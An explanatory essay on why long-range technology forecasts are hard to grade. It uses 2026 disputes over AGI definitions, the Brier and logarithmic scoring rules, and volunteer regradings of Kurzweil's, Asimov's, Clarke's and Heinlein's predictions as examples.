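# Scoring long-range technology predictions when resolution criteria are vague

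## What it takes to grade a forecast

Grading a forecast means comparing the prediction with what happened and giving it a mark. A forecast of rain tomorrow can be graded in a day with a rain gauge. Attempts to grade predictions about technology several decades ahead often fail, partly because of the long wait but also because the wording is vague. When the date arrives, people may have all the facts they want about the technology and still disagree about whether the prediction came true, because its author never defined its terms.

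Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more, ran into this when its staff went looking for old ones to check. Many were too loosely worded to mark right or wrong, and few came with a probability. Forecasts of artificial intelligence have the same trouble. "Human-level AI by 2045" sounds definite enough, but a grader in 2045 would have to ask:

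- Which humans? A typical adult, a specialist in each field and the best person alive set very different bars. *A Definition of AGI*, a paper with contributors from some thirty institutions, uses "a well-educated adult" and takes its yardstick from a psychological theory of human cognition.
- Which tasks? Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, judged that the AI of 2026 beat people at some cognitive tasks and still did worse than almost everyone at others. With abilities that uneven, "most tasks" and "all tasks" could come true years apart.
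- At what cost? If a system can do an accountant's work, but only for a thousand dollars an hour, one grader will call it human-level and another will object that no firm would use it.
- Shown by whom? The company selling the system, an outside examiner and a panel of experts might each reach a different verdict.
- With what probability? If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a fine result for someone who gave each of them 50% and a poor one for someone who gave each 90%, as Open Philanthropy points out.

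Even "by 2045" is ambiguous by a year, since some readers will take it to mean before 2045 begins and others before it ends.

### The same problem in 2026

The idea is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In September 2026, people in the industry disagreed about whether the term applied to a real system, GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, conceded at a press briefing that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to an account quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, leaves out the hedge and reports Brockman as saying that Astra qualifies. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also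 announced that AGI had arrived, for the second time that year according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind and is its Chief AGI Scientist, disagreed. He helped coin the term "AGI". According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on a Financial Times interview, Legg thought that Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own definition, which the report gives as the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work. So Brockman and Legg could have agreed on OpenAI's definition and still graded the same model differently.

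Legg's own forecast is much better specified than "human-level AI by 2045". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* defines the two levels of AGI he uses. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including feats such as developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026 he still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028.

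This forecast has a reference group, a date, a probability and a test. A system must first pass a broad suite of ordinary human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to every detail of the system then search for months for something it cannot do. If they find nothing, the system passes. Smaller gaps remain. Someone has to write the suite, pay the teams and persuade a company to open up its most valuable model, and the teams need a rule for which weak points are too trivial to report. Because the search takes months, a system finished just before the deadline could not pass until after it. Whether Legg would then have been right depends on whether the forecast is about when the system is built or when it passes the test.

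The wording of Legg's definition has also changed. In an earlier post, he defined AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, complained that this lowered the bar from what the two of them had discussed in public the year before. Anyone grading "Legg's AGI forecast" must therefore first choose which definition to use.

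Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years off. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that good marks on narrow tests would not be enough. Hassabis has also proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity unaided, as Einstein did in 1915. Physicists could judge the result fairly easily by comparing the equations, but the test would be harder to run. Somebody would have to assemble a body of text with no trace of later physics, train a capable model on that alone and decide how much prompting to allow. The test also fits the definition poorly, because nearly every human would fail it and a system might pass it while being very bad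 at things any adult can do.

The two forecasts give nearly the same date, around 2028, but they define AGI differently. A system that could do every kind of ordinary office work in 2028 but could not produce a new physical theory would meet Legg's definition of minimal AGI but not Hassabis's definition of AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg and Hassabis also co-direct the institute, a forum for essays on AGI, and that its launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That definition is close to what Legg elsewhere calls full AGI.

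### Resolution, and what a clairvoyant could answer

Forecasting platforms, websites where people put probabilities on dated questions and receive scores, try to prevent disputes over how to grade a forecast. Each question comes with resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding how it came out. The decision, called the resolution, can be yes, no, or some value. The platform can also annul the question or mark it ambiguous, in which case nobody receives a score. Writing criteria consists mostly of operationalization, which means replacing a vague term with something people can observe and check.

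A checkable question that replaces a vague one never matches it exactly. Suppose someone wants to know whether the US Congress will restrict a certain kind of gun purchase, and asks whether one particular bill will get 51 votes in the Senate. Anyone can check that, but if the same provisions pass inside a larger bill, the question resolves "no" even though Congress has restricted the purchases. The letter of the question (what its words literally say) then differs from its intent (what its author wanted to learn). Asking whether Congress will enact "a bill such as" this one would be closer to the intent, but someone would have to decide what "such as" covers. A common compromise is to follow the intent where the wording is ambiguous and the letter where it is clear, but this fails when people disagree about whether the wording is clear.

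Decision analysis, the discipline of breaking hard choices into explicit options, probabilities and values, has a test for wording. Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, calls it the clarity test; others call it the clairvoyance test. It involves an imaginary clairvoyant who can see every future newspaper, every instrument reading and any quantity that anyone could determine. An event is clearly defined if the clairvoyant could say whether it happened without first asking what you meant. Howard later added in his teaching that the clairvoyant has perfect knowledge but no judgment, and so cannot help by deciding what would be reasonable.

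A clairvoyant who knew how every machine performed on every task in 2045 still couldn't grade "Human-level AI by 2045" without knowing which tasks the forecaster meant. Legg's version is more specific, but the clairvoyant couldn't grade it either, because it depends on the results of a months-long search that no one carried out.

Forecasts that can still be graded tend to extend a series of measurements that somebody was already taking. Open Philanthropy's examples, most of which fit this pattern, include a 1977 forecast of the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000, a 1972 forecast of the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and a 1987 forecast of the share of German women in registered employment. Its examples of forecasts that are hopeless to grade include one from 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A grader would have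 to decide whether a chess computer counts, or a program that does well on IQ tests and nothing else. The 1964 prediction concerns something that did not yet exist and that nobody had a unit for, but it is also the one that most people would now rather see graded. The trade-off between questions that are easy to resolve and questions that matter is worst for new technology.

One general way around the clairvoyant's objection is to name a person who will rule on the outcome when the time comes. Open Philanthropy thinks this "human judge" approach could in principle make almost any imprecise forecast precise, though it would often be prohibitively expensive. The clairvoyant can then answer, since the judge's ruling is an event like any other, but the question has changed to what the judge will say.

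### Two scores

After a question resolves, a formula turns the stated probability into a score. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. That gives (1 − *p*)² for a yes and *p*² for a no. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25. The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and takes minus its natural logarithm: −ln *p* for a yes, −ln(1 − *p*) for a no. (Many people leave out the minus sign, and then higher is better.)

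| Forecast | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Logarithmic, if yes | Logarithmic, if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The main practical difference, shown in the last column, is that the Brier penalty for a confident mistake is at most 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

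Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. For the Brier score the proof is one line. If the forecaster believes *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it vanishes when *p* = *q*.

Scoring a forecast assumes that everyone agrees on the outcome, but vague wording can allow one reading on which the event happened and another on which it did not. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the graders settle on true and 0.49 if they settle on false, a difference of 0.40. Someone who says 70% about events that happen 70% of the time will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while someone who says 50% to everything will score 0.25. Forecasting skill therefore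 improves the average score by only 0.04 per question in this example. A single reading that goes the wrong way wipes out the gain from ten questions, which is most of the record for someone who has made a dozen long-range predictions.

### What a vague question rewards

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting their true probability of what the graders will announce. On a vague question, this differs from the probability of the event itself. Forecasters can anticipate the difference, so they have a reason to predict the graders' decision rather than the event.

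Say a forecaster believes that the event, as the question's author understands it, has probability 0.7. The forecaster also expects that graders will say "true" with probability 0.8 if it happened, and with probability 0.1 if it did not. The probability that they say "true" is then

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.56 + 0.03 = 0.59,

and by the proof above 0.59 is the best report. The forecaster is now predicting the graders.

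Forecasters who report their sincere probability can expect a worse score here. A strategic report of 0.59 gives an expected Brier score of 0.242, while the sincere 0.7 gives 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% with no knowledge of the subject. The logarithmic score ranks the three reports in the same order (0.677 for the strategic report, 0.693 for 50%, and 0.704 for the sincere one). The assumed error rates are modest, since graders who recognise the event four times in five and raise a false alarm one time in ten would be doing well on a question about AGI.

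In general, if graders say "true" with probability *a* when the event happened and *b* when it did not, the best report is *b* + *q*(*a* − *b*). With the numbers above, a forecaster should report 0.8 if certain the event will happen and 0.1 if certain it will not. Two people who put the event at 0.9 and 0.3 should report 0.73 and 0.31, so their reports differ by 0.42 although their beliefs differ by 0.6. If *a* equals *b*, the best report does not depend on *q*, and the graders' answers carry no information about the event.

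A reader who knew *a* and *b* could recover the forecaster's belief from the reported 0.59, since (0.59 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.7, and statisticians have ways to correct scores for judges' errors. But estimating those errors usually takes a set of cases in which someone knows the right answer, and human-level AI will arrive at most once. Forecasters also have to guess how the graders will judge, and their guesses will differ. A second forecaster who also believes the chance is 0.7, but expects strict graders with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.02, should report about 0.36. Readers could mistake the gap between 0.59 and 0.36 for a disagreement about technology, although the two forecasters differ only in how they expect to be graded.

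Even this calculation understates the problem with a vague question, because it assumes that the event either happened or didn't, and that graders sometimes get this wrong. Whether "human-level AI" has arrived may have no answer until someone picks a definition. In that case neither the 0.8 nor the 0.1 can be right or wrong, and forecasters can estimate only the probability that graders will say it has arrived.

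### Four sources of trouble

Undefined terms are the most familiar obstacle to grading a forecast. Another of the 1964 forecasts that Open Philanthropy quotes was that a central data store "with wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. The forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Vague wording does no harm when every reasonable reading gives the same answer, which is why some loosely worded forecasts are uncontroversially right or wrong. It causes problems when a forecast is true on some readings and false on others, as happened in September 2026. Forecasts about a technology that improves gradually are likely to spend some years in that position.

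A forecast also needs a probability, which better definitions cannot supply. Most of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019, for instance, don't include one. Graders can count how many came true, but they cannot compute a Brier score, and a count of hits rewards people who predict easy things. Open Philanthropy's example of an easy prediction is that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Words such as "likely" barely help, since people use them for very different degrees of confidence.

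Even when the criteria are clear, the evidence may be missing because nobody ran the test. The test may be expensive, the company that owns the system may not allow it, or people may have lost interest by the time it is due. Ordinary statistics have a smaller version of this problem. For a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, graders found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only from age 15. With AI, the missing evidence can decide the outcome. Suppose a question resolves yes only if a system has passed a demanding exam, and there is an even chance that anyone will hold the exam. A forecaster who is 70% sure that a capable system will exist should then say at most 35%, which a later reader will probably take as doubt about the technology.

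The last problem is that a proxy can stop tracking what it was chosen to measure. In early 2020, a question about the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases was meant to follow the epidemic, but for months the count depended heavily on how fast governments could roll out tests. AI benchmarks have the same weakness, because developers can work towards a published test, and a system may pass it without the general ability it was meant to indicate. More precise criteria make this worse because they leave graders less room to take such changes into account. An author who replaces undefined terms with an exact test therefore introduces the new risks that nobody will hold the test and that passing it will no longer matter.

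## Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who built reading machines for the blind and commercial speech-recognition systems. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in the present tense. He expected information technology to keep improving exponentially, and from that he inferred what people would wear, read and talk to. The predictions have dates, but most of their terms are undefined. There are at least five counts of how many predictions in the 2009 chapter were right, and they range from 30% to 94%.

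### How the volunteers graded

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran the most systematic of these counts. Armstrong first graded ten randomly chosen passages alone and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. Because a single assessor is unreliable when the judgements are subjective (Armstrong, 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*), Armstrong then asked for volunteers on the forum LessWrong and on Reddit's futurology board. Eighteen people offered to help and nine followed through.

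A companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, describes the procedure. Armstrong split the chapter into 172 statements. Each volunteer worked through them in a different random order, marking each one 1 (true), 2 (weakly true), 3 (cannot decide), 4 (weakly false) or 5 (false). Most volunteers did only part of the list, so without the random order they might all have graded the opening pages or picked the predictions they found most memorable. Together they made 531 assessments. The least active volunteer did 10, and Olivia Schaefer did all 172.

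Armstrong also gave the graders written rules:

- A statement counts as true if it came true in the United States by 2011. Armstrong allowed two extra years because Kurzweil seemed to have forced many predictions into a "ten years from now" format.
- Someone who believed the prediction in 1999 must have been able to profit from it. A forecast that made sense only afterwards earns nothing.
- Graders decide for themselves what words such as "many", "most" and "routinely" mean, by imagining how a reader in 1999 would have taken them.
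- An ambiguous statement gets no benefit of the doubt.
- Neighbouring statements supply context, but each grade covers only the statement itself.
- Trivial predictions count in full. "Computers will get faster" is simply true.

These rules leave each grader to decide what would count as a prediction coming true. Nine graders could set nine different thresholds for "routinely" and all follow the instructions. The rules on profit and triviality are also in tension, since nobody in 1999 could have made much money from knowing that computers would get faster.

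Malo Bourgon organised a second group on Youtopia, a website where volunteers collected points for useful tasks. These graders chose which statements to assess, and they could add a second opinion to an existing grade but not overwrite it. Their instructions left out the rule about judging each statement separately from the ones around it. They made 204 assessments, including 33 second opinions.

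### Five counts of one chapter

Of the nine volunteers' grades, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and 11% were "cannot decide". Schaefer supplied almost a third of the grades, but averaging by person instead of by grade changed the figures by only about a percentage point. The Youtopia group was harsher, with 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false, and slightly more than 10% "cannot decide". The reason is hard to know because the two groups differed in both their members and their rules. Perhaps some Youtopia graders marked a correct statement down because the sentence before it was wrong.

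Kurzweil had already graded his predictions for 2009 twice. In January 2010 he answered a blogger, Michael Anissimov, who had listed seven that looked wrong. According to the journalist John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), Kurzweil replied that 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were "entirely correct" and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he had raised the total to 147 and counted 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong.

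| Who graded | Items | Share counted as right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong alone | 10 passages | 50% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia | 171 | 30% |

Kurzweil's figures include "essentially correct" and the others include "weakly true". The table is generous to him in one way, because it leaves out his 17 "partially correct" items, some of which a volunteer might have called weakly true. If they go in, he found 144 of 147 predictions at least partly right, or 98%, and the volunteers found 42%. (The programmer Dan Luu, grading several futurists, gave Kurzweil only 7%, but worked from a Wikipedia list and not from this chapter.)

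Leniency about dates explains little of the gap. Kurzweil says he made his predictions by decade, so a miss of a year or two should not count against him. But only 12 of his 147 items depend on this, and if they were counted as wrong, his score would still be 78%. Armstrong's graders also had a two-year allowance.

How each grader divided the text into claims matters more. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true. The passage therefore scored one out of two, but it would have been marked false as a single claim, and anyone who had used it to plan for 2009 would have been badly misled.

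Kurzweil's own list splits some sentences into two items and counts some whole paragraphs as one. He split a sentence about games into two claims, that they would include immersive sights and sounds and that convincing touch would not yet be available, and marked both correct. He counted a five-sentence paragraph about talking to computers as a single item and marked it partially correct. Armstrong's list separates out one claim from that paragraph, that computers would often have animated personalities. Splitting successful predictions and grouping failed ones raises a forecaster's score, whatever the reason for doing it.

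Still, splitting predictions into more statements probably doesn't explain most of the difference. Suppose Armstrong's list was Kurzweil's with 25 extra statements created by splitting, and all 25 were false. Kurzweil would then have 127 out of 172, or 74%. How a compound claim is graded can matter more than how many statements it is split into. Armstrong rated half of his ten random passages at least weakly true, but a reader who graded the same passages gave Kurzweil 10% to 20%. The reader attributed the gap to having required every part of a passage to be right, while Armstrong rated a passage "weakly true" when most of it was right.

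### What counts as "common"

Much of the remaining gap comes from the words Kurzweil used for how widespread a technology would be. He predicted that three-dimensional chips would be commonly used, and defends this by pointing to image sensors and a few other kinds of chip that manufacturers already built in stacked layers. Rennie replied that such chips were a niche product, and cited a projection from a 2008 market survey that they would make up about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. The two largely agree on the facts but disagree about whether a technology is "common" when several companies sell it or when most buyers have it.

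Kurzweil usually chose the reading that was easier to satisfy. He had predicted that people would commonly speak to each other through translating telephones, and he cited as evidence phone apps released in 2009, one of which topped the app rankings in Japan. He had also predicted that people would typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He counted the printer and the desktop computer to get close to twelve, and added that multicore chips would soon take the number past a dozen. He rated his prediction that most text would be dictated "partially correct", although he conceded that most text was not dictated. Armstrong had marked the same passage false.

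Kurzweil also accuses his critics of selection bias, because they pick out a handful of failures and ignore the rest, and of reading old predictions through present-day marketing categories. He argues that in 1999 a "personal computer" could have meant any computer that serves one person, including a music player. The complaint about selection is fair against a blog post that lists seven items out of 108, but it doesn't apply to Armstrong's count, which covered every statement and was published after Kurzweil made the complaint. The complaint about categories has some force, since Armstrong's own rule was to read the words as people would have read them in 1999. But a reader in 1999 who was told that most portable computers would lack keyboards probably wouldn't have thought of cameras.

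Rennie objected in IEEE Spectrum that the predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". Kurzweil tends to judge a prediction by either its wording or its intent, whichever favors him. When the literal wording fails, he appeals to what he meant and calls the critics myopic. But he relied on the wording to defend his prediction of eyeglass displays that project images into the eye, saying that he never claimed they would be common.

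Rennie also quotes a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that "by 2010 computers will disappear". Taken literally, this was false. If it meant that phones, tablets and other small devices would do the work of computers, it was already coming true when he said it, because BlackBerry phones and tablet versions of Windows had been on sale for years. Armstrong's rule about profit helps here, because a forecast that only describes the present gives nobody an advantage.

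Kurzweil has bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. He also argues that if one passes in 2033, he will have lost the bet but his vision will still have been "essentially correct", because his critics expect the event to take centuries or never to happen. This is a reasonable argument about who understands technology better, but as a grading rule it sets no limit on how late a prediction can come true unless someone specifies one in advance.

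### The predictions for 2019

In 2020, Armstrong divided the book's chapter on 2019 into 105 statements and repeated the exercise. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (Armstrong, 2020) reports that 34 of 46 volunteers sent in grades and that 24 of them graded the whole list. They made 3,078 assessments, about 29 per statement, compared with three per statement in the earlier round. Armstrong kept the same scale and random ordering but removed the two-year allowance and told graders to ignore the effects of COVID-19. That instruction made a difference because Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, which was false in 2019 but became true for a time in 2020 because of the pandemic.

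Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse than those for 2009. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists 12% as true, 12% weakly true, 10% cannot decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false (the total is 101% because of rounding). Armstrong suggested regrading the predictions in 2029, in case Kurzweil was ten years early, and in 2039, in case things happen at half the speed he expected. Many of the predictions will stay true once they come true, so his score should rise with each regrading.

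Because each statement had so many grades, Armstrong could also measure how much the graders disagreed. He used the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a grade from the average. It is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, about 1.4 if the grades are spread evenly over all five answers, and 2 if half the graders say "true" and half say "false". Across the 105 statements, it averaged 0.97.

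The graders disagreed a lot. Based on Slashdot's percentages, the variance of all the grades together (the square of their standard deviation) is about 2.1. The standard deviation within a statement averaged 0.97, so the variance within a statement averaged at least 0.94. More than two fifths of the variation in the grades therefore came from people grading the same statement differently, and the rest came from some statements being truer than others.

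Statement 59 was that "the all-enveloping tactile environment is now widely available and fully convincing". Every grader marked it false, for a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0. "Widely" and "fully convincing" are vague, but nothing on sale in 2019 came close to satisfying them on any reading. The graders were unanimous on four other statements, which they also marked false. All five concern virtual reality or other ways of seeming to be physically present with someone, so they are largely one mistake counted five times.

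Graders disagreed most about statement 37, which said that "computation in general is everywhere", so that a student's lack of a computer "is rarely an issue". Its grades had the highest standard deviation, 1.7. On this scale, a figure that high is possible only if more than half of the graders chose an outright "true" or "false", with at least a fifth of all graders on each side. For example, 36% true, 36% false and 28% undecided would produce it. Armstrong suspects the disagreement came from the words "everywhere" and "rarely an issue", or from the unstated question of whom it is an issue for. Graders who agree on every statistic about computer ownership could still disagree about the statement, because one who pictures a university where every student has a laptop and a phone will say "true", and one who pictures a child doing homework on a parent's phone will say "false".

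The next most divisive statement, with 1.6, was that electronic devices had "fully replaced" rotating memories and other electromechanical parts. Armstrong considered it plainly false, and data centres still ran on spinning disks. The graders who disagreed may have been thinking of phones and laptops, where the change had largely happened. Kurzweil had judged his 2009 prediction that memory would be "completely electronic" similarly loosely, marking it correct because personal devices with flash memory outnumbered those with disk drives.

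According to statement 20, people would have "fully recognized" by 2019 that the brain consists of many specialised regions, each with its own pattern of connections. More than 46% of graders chose "cannot decide". The phrase "fully recognized" leaves open who has to recognise it, but one reader objected instead that anatomists had known this for a very long time. In the book, the sentence leads up to claims about reverse-engineering the brain and may not have been meant as a forecast. Armstrong had extracted everything phrased as a prediction, without judging whether it was trivial. Some graders who answered "cannot decide" may have meant that they didn't know the neuroscience, and others that there was nothing to grade.

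Statement 20 also shows a weakness in using the standard deviation to detect vagueness. If every grader had chosen "cannot decide", the standard deviation would have been 0, the same as for statement 59. With 46% of the answers in the middle, it cannot exceed about 1.5, however much the other graders disagree. Finding badly worded predictions therefore also requires the share of undecided grades. Even together, the two numbers show only whether the vagueness affected the grades in 2019. Statement 59, for example, would have divided the graders if a passable touch suit had been on sale.

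Graders can also disagree because some of them have their facts wrong. One reader of the 2013 results proposed showing graders Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to grade again. If they changed their marks, they had not known about the technology, and if they didn't, they understood the wording of the predictions differently from him. This would have been a good test of Kurzweil's complaint that his critics do not know the current state of technology.

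### No probabilities and no baseline

Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his predictions, so nobody can say whether he was overconfident in individual ones. Leaving out the undecided grades and counting "weakly true" as true, about 26% of the grades for 2019 were favourable. If he had given every statement a 25% chance, his average Brier score would have been about 0.19, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If he had given every statement 90%, it would have been 0.60. The book's confident prose suggests something nearer 90%, but readers have to guess. Armstrong could still compare Kurzweil's opinion of his own record with other people's, and concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

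"Acceptable" needs a standard of comparison, and the exercise had none. Armstrong argued that even 30% is far above chance, since a specific prediction can fail in many more ways than it can succeed. Several readers asked what the chance rate was. If it means the success rate of random statements about the future, it is close to zero, but anyone can beat that with obvious predictions, such as that the Earth will still orbit the sun. The statement that the 2019 graders rated truest, with a mean score of 1.3, was "the existence of the human underclass continues as an issue". Armstrong defended it on the grounds that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. It is very hard to judge fairly in hindsight how obvious a prediction was, and Armstrong's graders were instructed not to try.

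Rennie's article shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Admirers praise Kurzweil for predicting in a 1990 book that people would shop and look things up through networked computers. But the French government had been giving away terminals for its Minitel network since 1981, and almost three million were in use by 1987. Kurzweil was far-sighted compared with the average American of 1990, but someone who had lived in Paris would already have known such a service. He did expect it to become portable and wireless.

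A fair test would have needed other people's forecasts from the same time. One reader proposed asking non-experts which of Kurzweil's new predictions they agree with, then checking ten years later whether he had done better than they had. Another reader thought such a record might already exist for the 1999 book. The reader had bought it in high school when it came out, had noted in the margins whether each prediction seemed right, and offered to look for the copy at home.

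## Twentieth-century technology forecasts graded decades later

Kurzweil is known for bold predictions, so his record may not show much about people who simply think hard about future technology. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how accurate such people's predictions had been. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics often replied that nobody can say anything useful about events that far off. In 2022 Karnofsky commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century.

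Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, explains the choice. The three had predicted a lot about technology but were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Karnofsky half-remembered the phrase "Big Three", searched for it and took the names that came up. Arb graded only their nonfiction. Some selection bias may remain, since one commenter on Karnofsky's post suspected that writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly would have struggled to become classics.

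### How Arb built the list

Arb's Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, with hired contractors, took about eight weeks. They gathered 475 files, roughly a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them by software and by eye. They dropped predictions that had nothing to do with technology and recorded four things about each of the others:

- Correctness. A prediction got 2 if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong.
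- Subject. Arb separated claims about what technology could do from claims about its effects on the economy or on culture.
- Difficulty, on a scale from 1 (already generally known) through 2 (expert consensus), 3 (speculative but on trend) and 4 (above trend, or oddly detailed) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).
- Date. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

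Arb did not try to record how confident the writers were. Karnofsky considered their confidence a separate matter from whether they could make interesting predictions that came true, and he suspected that people in their day were less encouraged to express uncertainty.

The invented dates sometimes changed what a prediction meant. Clarke wrote in *Profiles of the Future* that the time would "certainly come" when surgeons could operate on patients a world away. Arb's spreadsheet dates this prediction to 1997 and marks it wrong, commenting that remote surgery is "rare and dodgy". But Clarke said only that it would happen eventually, so missing a particular date can't make his prediction wrong.

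The short labels in the spreadsheet could also change a prediction's meaning. Clarke wrote that we "may one day" have machines that organise solid matter "from the atoms upwards". Arb labelled this "3D printing" and marked it right, although 3D printers don't build things from atoms. A book Clarke published in 1986 describes life in 2019 through invented people and events, so the graders also had to find predictions in something close to fiction. They extracted "flying car" from a passage that compares unstable atoms to teenagers in stolen "stratocruisers", and marked it wrong.

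In the same book, Clarke made a prediction similar to "human-level AI by 2045", writing that in 2019 AI would "be flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities". Arb gave it the middle grade and commented "Not right but not totally wrong". Probably only a halt in AI research would have made it totally wrong, because a system can be "flirting with the beginnings" of an ability while being nowhere near it.

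Arb had no fixed rule for grading claims this vague. Clarke's remark that people should start worrying about "a higher level of values" for AI got full marks, although the grader found it "almost too vague to mean anything". A claim about the quality of television, which the grader called "essentially unfalsifiable", got the middle grade.

### The results

Karnofsky counted only the 458 predictions with horizons of at least 30 years whose target dates had passed. The post's percentages exclude predictions given the middle grade. The last column below includes them and counts them all as wrong.

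| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, middle grade left out | Share right, middle grade counted as wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Clarke's hits seemed less impressive, and many of his predictions were about the details of rocketry and hard to score. Heinlein's record looked bad. Some of his successes were predictions such as the absence of time travel. He also predicted in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another that it probably would not, so one of the two was bound to be right.

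Asimov's score in this study depends heavily on how the middle grade is counted. On the strictest set of predictions, those about technology alone with a definite date and a difficulty of 4 or 5, he got five right and one wrong, with four graded in the middle. His score of 83% excludes those four, and counting them as misses would lower it to 50%.

### One prediction, four grades

Around 1950 Heinlein listed his predictions for the year 2000. The list began "Interplanetary travel is waiting at your front door — C.O.D ..." C.O.D. means cash on delivery.

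Arb took this to mean commercial trips between planets, which would make it wrong. A commenter on Karnofsky's post, simon, read it as a conditional prediction that the technology would be ready and people could travel to other planets if someone was willing to pay, and thought Heinlein was right on that reading. Arb's data collector replied that C.O.D. suggested something so cheap and normal that nobody had to pay up front, so "you" must be a consumer and not a government. In response, simon argued that if the trip were cheap, Heinlein would have had no reason to add that you must pay for it.

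Heinlein returned to the prediction in 1966 and wrote that "now we are paying for it and the cost is high". This supports simon's view that government spending counted as payment. As simon noticed, it also makes the prediction harder to defend, because interplanetary travel should have followed payment, and nobody has yet travelled to another planet. The data collector thought Heinlein was dishonest in old age and gave little weight to his later comments.

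The novelist John C. Wright had graded the same list years before in *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions* (2007). He took the sentence to mean that no technical obstacle remained, counted robot probes as partial fulfilment and gave it a B, his grade for predictions whose opposite would now seem absurd. That is a low bar if the opposite is that no rocket would ever leave the atmosphere, but some people in authority did make such claims. Wright quotes an Astronomer Royal who called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956.

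A fourth defensible verdict is to give no grade. If the forecast was conditional on someone paying for a crewed trip to another planet, and nobody has, there is nothing to grade.

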